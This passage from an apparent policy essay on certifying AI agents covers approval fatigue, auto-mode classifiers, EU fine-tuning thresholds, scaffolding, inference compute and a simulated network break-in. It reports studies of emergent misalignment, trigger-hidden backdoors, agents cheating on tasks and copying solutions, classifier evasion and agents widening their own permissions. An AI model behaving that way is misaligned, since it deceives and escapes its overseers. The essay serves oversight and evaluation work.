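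Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. People may also have been giving the agent harder work or trusting it more. Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

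Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in. It argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

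That is plausible for programming, where a person can often run the code again or restore an earlier version. It's less plausible for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, where an interruption even one second later is too late. Not all the interruptions were safety checks. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells these agents, which are worth more to customers if they need fewer approvals.

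### A user who approves everything

Suppose a programmer installs a coding agent that asks for approval before every command and that an issuer has certified at level 4, the approver level. The programmer reads the first few hundred requests carefully and finds nothing wrong, but a month later approves everything automatically. The certificate may no longer apply, even though the provider hasn't changed the model, the tools or the scaffold.

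Many coding agents have a setting that stops their requests for approval. If the programmer has turned it on, level 4 no longer describes the agent, because it can act without waiting for anyone. It isn't quite level 5 either, because the programmer can still interrupt and redirect it. A certificate is supposed to state the highest level at which the agent can operate, and the setting was there from the beginning, so the issuer should have tested the agent with the setting on or stated that the certificate covers only sessions with it off.

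If the programmer instead clicks "yes" each time without reading, the certificate still applies, because the agent has the same specifications and environment and still stops and waits. However, the certificate is no longer good evidence of safety if the issuer assumed that the programmer would catch dangerous commands. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4, but their rules for renewal don't cover it.

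Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports nearly the same approval rate, 97.1%, for Amazon's coding agent over one week. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

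Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures suggest that a month of habit weakened the programmer's reviewing less than it seems. Out of 100 dangerous commands, a fresh reviewer would let through 83 and a tired one 95, about 14% more, so most of the protection was already missing on the first day. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone with valuable files to lose might catch more. Even so, an issuer shouldn't assume that an approval step works until it has measured how many dangerous commands real approvers catch.

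People have reasons for not reading everything their agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it can run any code in the file. Agents can also produce too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

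A provider shouldn't treat a month of approvals as a request for more autonomy. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that learned from their past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust and widen its own permissions. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

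Asking users about larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans give them more to disagree with. But consultation can also fail. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options on each decision, chosen by a coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half still rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Although the analysts made every decision, as a level 3 agent's user might, the coin flip largely determined the result.

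### When more autonomy means less risk

The strongest objection to autonomy levels is that they describe a product's interface rather than its risk. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks risky ones. If the agent can't find a safer way, it asks the user, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most actions no longer wait for a person, so the agent has more autonomy.

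The agent's risk seems to have gone down. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands given to the human testers, missing 116 where the testers had missed 910. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users may choose different modes for different work. Still, a rule based on autonomy levels would have required a new certificate for the change that made the agent safer in tests, but no action when the programmer stopped reading.

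The levels are also a poor guide to which jobs are riskier. In the February study, Anthropic had Claude score groups of actions from 1 to 10. Automated checks of whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a level 4 agent poses similar risks to a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to do what the level 5 agent does alone.

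An autonomy level is meant to be one input to a risk assessment, like a level of driving automation. A certificate also covers the agent's tools and environment, and the level helps an assessor decide what to test. The assessor would test whether an agent at level 2 or 3 asks for help at the right moment, and would mainly test long-term planning at levels 4 and 5. The TrustX framework uses the five levels this way, to describe autonomy within a wider classification of risk.

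This answers the complaint that levels aren't risk scores, but the assessor still needs to know how well the approver works. An operating scope could set a minimum, such as requiring the approver to block at least 85% of a standard set of dangerous commands before they run. Another person could check this for a classifier, a human reviewer or both together. Auto mode would have met this requirement on the commands in Anthropic's test, but the human testers would not have.

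*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that users may have little or no control over an automated reviewer such as a classifier. If an attacker finds a command that the classifier reliably misses, the same command may work against every customer. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers may do this much better than the testers did if the classifier handles the routine requests, because they will have fewer requests to review and more time to read each one.

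## Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. It can teach the model a house style for letters or remove the refusals that its provider trained into it. Either way, an assessor who tested the original model has not tested the one the customer now runs.

### Two ways to fine-tune a model

Suppose a chain of clinics wants a model to write referral letters in its own style. It has 20,000 old letters of about 500 tokens (short fragments of text) each, or about 10 million tokens in total.

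The clinics could upload the letters to a provider's fine-tuning service. The provider trains the model on its own machines, keeps the new weights and gives the clinics access over the internet. It can inspect the letters, refuse the job, test the result, keep its usual filters in place and later shut the model down.

The clinics could instead download an open-weight model and train it on their own computers, where the original provider sees neither the letters nor the trained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that needs relatively little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The clinics can later remove the adapter or share it as a separate file.

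Under the operating scope described earlier, any new weights make a new configuration, whoever trained them. In applying EU law, the European Commission (2025) instead treats everything a provider does to its model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a customer fine-tunes a model through a service, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A provider that keeps the weights might therefore still be responsible for the clinics' version.

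### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tunes it takes on a provider's duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't clearly define a model either, so it is unclear whether some modified models are regulated.

The Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third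 of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

A standard estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. If the clinics fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters, they need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Suppose the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The clinics are nowhere near any of the thresholds:

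| What the clinics know about the original | Threshold (operations) | Compared with their job | Tokens they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations | 2 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 times larger | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁴ | 800,000 times larger | 8 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²² | 8,000 times larger | 80 billion |

The model's size cancels out in the first row, so the clinics would become a provider only if they trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

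A company that crosses the threshold has to document its modification, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce those risks. The Commission expects this only in "exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

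### For and against a simple threshold

The clinics can apply this rule with a calculator. If they had to show that their letter-writing model was no more useful to a bioterrorist than the original, they would probably give up or ignore the law. A relative threshold also makes sense because training a larger model on the same letters takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would apply more often to people who modify large models than to people who make the same change to small ones.

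The rule also divides responsibility. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. It makes sense for one company with a safety team to test for these effects once, instead of having thousands of customers each do so, but only if that company actually tests what cheap fine-tuning can do to its model.

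In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg respond to an earlier draft of the rule. They agree that it is clear and easy to enforce, and would keep the one-third threshold as a baseline. But they object that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot, and that some modifications involve no training. In their example, an organisation makes a chatbot by fine-tuning a highly capable model on hate speech. The chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act, and the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider either, nobody has to test the chatbot.

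They would add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the modification. A company would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute or if the scan found a major new risk. They think fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would generally raise no major concern, but fine-tuning on hate speech would. The scan would catch the hate bot without burdening the clinics much. However, someone would have to predict from the training data what the model will learn, which would have been very hard in some experiments.

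### Insecure code and risky financial advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", for example asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

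When the researchers changed the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model learned to write flawed code, not just on the code itself. A consequence scan might well have predicted that the first model would write insecure code, but surely not that it would recommend enslaving people. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. That model was misaligned only with the trigger, so an assessor who didn't know the trigger could have tested it and found nothing wrong.

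Even at 500 tokens per example, the whole dataset would contain three million tokens, less than a third as many as the clinics' letters.

The effect isn't limited to code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then tried activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs without changing its weights. Two versions reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised the honesty score well above its original level. Evidently, a model's behaviour can also change a great deal without further training.

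A short test could miss such damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but varied a lot between questions. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal signals, recorded before fine-tuning while it read the test questions. An assessor with access to those signals might be able to choose better questions.

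These researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and referral letters are much less likely to have such an effect. The models are also old, and current ones may be less susceptible. But the experiments still show that compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A few million tokens of insecure code can be worse than a billion tokens of Portuguese case law, so an assessor can't assume that a model that passes after a large fine-tuning job would also pass after every smaller one.

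### Comparing the model before and after

An assessor could instead test how much the behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, discusses this approach as well as proxies such as compute and the amount of data. The assessor could compare capability profiles, which record how well each model does in different areas, or answers to individual questions. If the original and modified models both score 80% on a medical exam but fail different questions, only comparing individual answers reveals the difference.

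The changes that matter most to the clinics may be unrelated to the style of their letters. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases after fine-tuning, down from 29.0% before. The clinics would want to know about a change like that before using their model, even if its letters were excellent.

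*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a full audit of the kinds of fine-tuning it studied takes minutes to hours of computing time, and concludes that access to the model is the larger obstacle. It also warns that test results for one fine-tuned model don't describe the next one made by the same recipe. If the clinics retrain every month on new letters, they need to test each version, or enough versions to estimate how much the results vary.

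An operating scope could therefore allow fine-tuning under stated conditions. The clinics might be allowed to train on their own letters if each new version passes a fixed set of tests and no safety score falls by more than two percentage points. The tests would have to include subjects outside the letters, since that is where emergent misalignment appears. This works best when the provider runs the fine-tuning, because the provider can then withhold each new version until it passes.

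### What a compute test misses

"Fine-tuned" is also a vague description of a change. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list 48 ways to adapt a trained model, grouped into nine families that range from specialising a model for a task to deleting knowledge from it. They describe each technique by six properties:

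- what it changes, such as the weights or the text the model receives
- its goal
- the data it needs
- how long the change lasts
- how much of the model it affects
- the type of model it works on

The paper gives the example of a hospital that records in its change log only that it "fine-tuned" a model on recent data and added new clinical guidelines. A reader can't tell whether the hospital changed the original weights, or whether the model was trained on the guidelines or looks them up. Under the taxonomy, the hospital would record that it trained a removable adapter on a small labelled dataset, left the original weights frozen and put the guidelines in a searchable collection of documents. An assessor would then know what to test and what to remove if something went wrong.

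The one-third rule registers only the compute spent on training, so it catches few of the 48. The main gaps are these:

| What changes | Examples | Why the one-third rule misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through limited training | Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA adapters | The training is far too small |
| Weights, through direct calculation | Merging two models, editing a stored fact, erasing a concept | It takes little or no training |
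| Size or precision of the weights | Compression | The compute needed is small compared with the original training |
| Internal signals while the model runs | Activation steering | The weights stay the same |
| Text the model receives | Instructions, retrieved documents | The weights stay the same |

With very little compute, someone could edit a model so that it gives the maximum daily dose of venlafaxine as 2,250 mg instead of 225 mg. The edited model would probably score almost the same on general tests. Merging two models can produce behavior that can't be traced to either of them, so good test results for both would be weak evidence about the merged model.

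Afdideh and colleagues point out that the consequences of a technique also depend on what the system is for, so the same document search may need much more scrutiny in a hospital than in customer support. Their scheme is useful for recording what changed, but they don't propose a threshold of their own, so somebody still has to decide whether the change matters.

### Why a scope can't hold after the weights are public

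Once a provider publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them chooses the users, tools, autonomy and scaffold. They can also leave out filters that run alongside the model, since these are separate software. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove the model's refusals. If the provider later discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but the provider is unlikely to notice a breach on someone else's computer. EU law also gives some providers a reason to avoid certain restrictions. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from several documentation duties only if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The European Commission accepts reasonable, safety-related restrictions on use, but not a research-only licence or one that requires extra permission above a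 certain number of users. A provider that tried to limit its model to a small, well-understood group of users could therefore lose the exemption.

A hospital can set and enforce an operating scope for its own product built on an open-weight model, but the scope covers only that hospital's copy. To certify the weights themselves, an assessor has to include everything people could realistically build from them in the set of permitted configurations, and estimate the worst of these before release.

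### Training the worst version first

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they gave it tools for writing and running code and trained it to find hidden data in security exercises.

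The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed-weight model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test gives much better evidence about an open-weight model than a test of the version the provider intends people to use. It also addresses the main weakness of the one-third rule, because the original provider tests what modification could do. But the result is only as reliable as OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous. Outsiders have years to try, and can use better data, tools and training methods as they appear. OpenAI also tested only two fields, so the result is not evidence about other risks, such as fraud or accidental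 misalignment.

The comparison with other open-weight models is the weaker part of the argument. If ten providers in turn publish a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, the total increase could be large even though every release passed the same test. A fixed limit on capability would avoid this.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A provider can also try to make the worst version less capable by removing dangerous material from the training data. Suppose a model trained on everything scores 90% on a hacking test, and the same model trained without material about cyberattacks scores 80%. That is still well above the 30% that the provider's previous model scored.

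The filter doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%. But the filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, because the general improvement between versions outweighs the filter's effect. This could easily happen in practice, since hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which customers want. Filtering may work better for rarer knowledge that few customers need, such as how to grow a particular pathogen.

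Leaving knowledge out of a model has an advantage over training it to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge. But someone with the weights can still train the model on material about cyberattacks, or give it that material to read while it works. The filter's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse. A worst-case test could measure this by fine-tuning the filtered model on attack material and recording how much data and compute it takes to bring the score from 80% back to 90%.

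## Scaffolding and inference compute

A model can become more capable after an assessor tests it, even if its weights don't change. The scaffold can give it better instructions, store notes for it, let it try again or run many copies together. Users can also buy more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works, so that it reasons for longer. Several such techniques were already in use when Davidson and colleagues surveyed them in 2023 as "post-training enhancements".

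### Fixing one bug with and without a scaffold

Suppose a clinic's booking software sends reminders an hour late after the clocks go forward. A programmer pastes the file that sends them into a chatbot and asks for a fix. The chatbot's fix subtracts an hour, which assumes that the software stores local times. But another file, which the programmer didn't paste, stores them in universal time. The reminders are now right in summer but an hour early in winter.

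In a scaffold, the same model might work like this:

1. Its instructions tell it to reproduce a fault before changing anything.
2. It asks to search the code, and the scaffold returns the file that stores the times.
3. It writes a test that books one appointment in January and one in July. The scaffold runs the test, and July fails.
4. It reasons for several thousand tokens about which file to change, then writes a fix. July passes, but an older test for cancelled appointments now fails, so it revises the fix.
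5. When the record of the work gets too long, the scaffold replaces the early part with a summary.
6. The scaffold has meanwhile started nine other copies on the same bug. It runs every test on all ten fixes and keeps one that passes.

If ten copies of a model each have a 20% chance of fixing a bug and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real attempts tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain also depends on having tests to identify a correct fix, because otherwise the programmer doesn't know which of the ten to use.

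### More tokens for the same model

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a larger token budget. The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold and let them use far more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
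|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The two programming tests already had generous limits, which probably explains part of the difference.

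The models could also submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. A hacker usually gets this kind of feedback, because a stolen password either works or doesn't, but a patient asking about chest pain does not. On the medical test, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

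Hacking ability does respond to larger budgets. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget,

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens),

so each doubling added about the same amount, *b*. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost around $10. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens to save money could therefore miss attacks that almost anyone can afford.

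More tokens don't help indefinitely. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. On harder tasks, the agents spent extra tokens refining their initial strategy, even when the task needed a different one.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) (a "harness" is a scaffold). Those scores are approximate, because Dan, Da and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the test's 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). They also found that a scaffold with internet access can inflate a score. One frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up when they blocked the site hosting those solutions.

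Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, at least in programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Dan and colleagues found that, for open-weight models, the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. But a scaffold's effect can be hard to see on easy tests. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so a better scaffold could barely raise its score.

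Scaffolds also have no fixed order from weak to strong. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of how well scaffolds agree on model rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. An assessor can treat a budget of 50 million tokens as wider than one of 10 million, but can't assume that a pass in Codex covers Claude Code. A scope would have to name the scaffolds the assessor tested.

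Some results about a model's conduct may carry over better between scaffolds. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents cheat on machine-learning tasks when a shortcut is available. Moving to a shared scaffold changed GPT-5.4's rate from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 matched runs per model, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

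### Elicitation and certificates

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out that a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. The evaluator may have used a poor scaffold or stopped too early. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, but a certificate requires an upper bound on risk.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. In a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A certificate based on the 5% result would have been wrong as soon as somebody published the scaffold.

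Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. For misuse, however, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at eliciting those capabilities, which they accept is possible in principle. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions of a model without safety training. They can probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service, and they can't use scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

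OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which treats a single round of elicitation as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". To account for this, OpenAI adds safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop holding, and a much better scaffold would be an obvious condition to include.

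The EU's code of practice lists increased inference compute among the changes that can call for a new assessment. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the code also requires evaluators to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the way the provider expects people to use the model. They might do this by adjusting the scaffold, tools and compute, for example by testing an agent for longer than ten minutes if customers will run it overnight.

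Practice varied widely among the 2025 models in the comparison. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at some hacking exercises, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50. For several other companies, the institute found no mention of such measures. The standard also lets the evaluator decide which misusers to match. A lone fraudster with $100 and a government with $10 million would require very different tests, so a certificate should state the largest assumed attacker budget.

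### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used a team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The agents proved that a smoothly moving fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens.

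Factors other than the number of agents also contributed to their success. OpenAI gave groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches, which may have helped them avoid getting stuck on one poor strategy. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI gave their solution to the others and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. It also passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

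Testing one agent would reveal little about the limits of such a team. Suppose an assessor runs a single agent on a dangerous task 1,000 times and it never succeeds. Its chance of success per run could be one in a million, in which case 10,000 independent agents would have a 1% chance of at least one success. It could also easily be one in 1,000, and then at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the team's chance is below 5%, the assessor would need nearly 600,000 single-agent runs without a success.

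Even that calculation assumes that the agents don't cooperate. If one agent proves a small step and another builds on it, the team can solve a problem that no single agent could solve in any number of attempts. The assessor could instead test teams of one, ten, 100 and 1,000 agents and measure how quickly results improve with team size. A sensible scope would stop at the largest team tested, because extrapolating to larger teams would require confidence that nothing new happens at those sizes.

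A single-agent test still shows some of what the team can do, since the team includes that agent. It can also reveal bad conduct, which becomes more serious in a large team. If one agent in 1,000 ignores an instruction to stay off other people's systems, a team of 10,000 would have about ten agents that ignore it.

### The conditions behind a $168 break-in

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

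| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network. In a real company, somebody might notice the attack during those 15 hours and stop it. The paper also reports that a setup error gave the model extra access, which may have spared it a difficult first step.

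These conditions all made the break-in easier, but the test still shows that the public product's safety depends heavily on its safeguards, since the underlying model can carry out such an attack. The result would apply almost directly to a scope that allowed some customers to use the model without safeguards, at least for networks that nobody monitors. Somebody with a better scaffold might also do it for less than $168.

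### Could a compute budget work like a weight limit?

A scope could cap the compute for each task, as an aircraft's manual caps its take-off weight. Providers already count tokens for billing, so software could enforce the cap and an outsider could check it. A model's failure at one budget also implies failure at smaller ones. If it can't complete an attack with 50 million tokens in a given scaffold, it can't complete it with the first 10 million.

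In some products, a cap would barely affect honest users. Scores on the medical test above, for example, barely improved beyond 16,000 tokens. A cap might also hinder attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on a set of hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive security work. However, mathematicians and drug researchers would often need an exemption.

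The right spending cap would also keep changing. A $200 cap would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful break-ins but fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run, so a dollar cap set for one model is a poor guide for another. Nobody can impose a cap on copies of open-weight models that run on other people's machines.

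The main weakness is that users can split a task. An attack divided between two sessions is just as dangerous, whereas a heavy load divided between two flights is safe because each flight is light enough. The first session can map the network and write notes, and the second can start from those notes, much as a scaffold continues from a summary. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a computer system. But their attempts were independent, and passing notes between them would recover some of what splitting loses. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, past a certain point, extra tokens are more useful in several separate sessions than in one long session.

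The Navier–Stokes team would have stayed within a fairly modest limit per agent. It used 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, each agent's tokens would cost about $650.

A cap therefore has to apply to a customer's total use, with identity checks to stop one person from opening hundreds of accounts. That would make a very large attack harder to hide, but it wouldn't stop a $168 break-in, which costs less than many programmers spend on AI in a month. The provider also can't tell from the total whether 10,000 agents are working on one problem or 10,000 employees are asking separate questions. It could tell if it also ran the scaffold, because it would see the agents exchanging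 messages, and it could then limit how many work together. If the customer runs the scaffold, the provider may see only 10,000 separate streams of requests.

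## Which changes already require a new assessment

Some rules already require a new assessment when a provider changes a model's configuration without changing its weights, for example by adding a browser or letting customers use five times as many tokens. The most detailed of these rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

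The code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it, while others have to show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Its chairs say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they wrote it for about five to 15 providers.

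### When a justification stops holding

Before releasing a model, the provider must complete a Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.2 of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the report to justify accepting the model's systemic risks and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

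These conditions are the closest thing to an operating scope in the current rules for general-purpose models. The provider lists the circumstances in which its argument for accepting a risk fails, rather than the configurations it permits. For example, a provider might accept a model's hacking risk because single agents, each given 50 million tokens, failed to break into any test network. It might then write that the argument fails if customers can use more than 50 million tokens on a task, if agents can work in teams, or if somebody publishes a much better scaffold.

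Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

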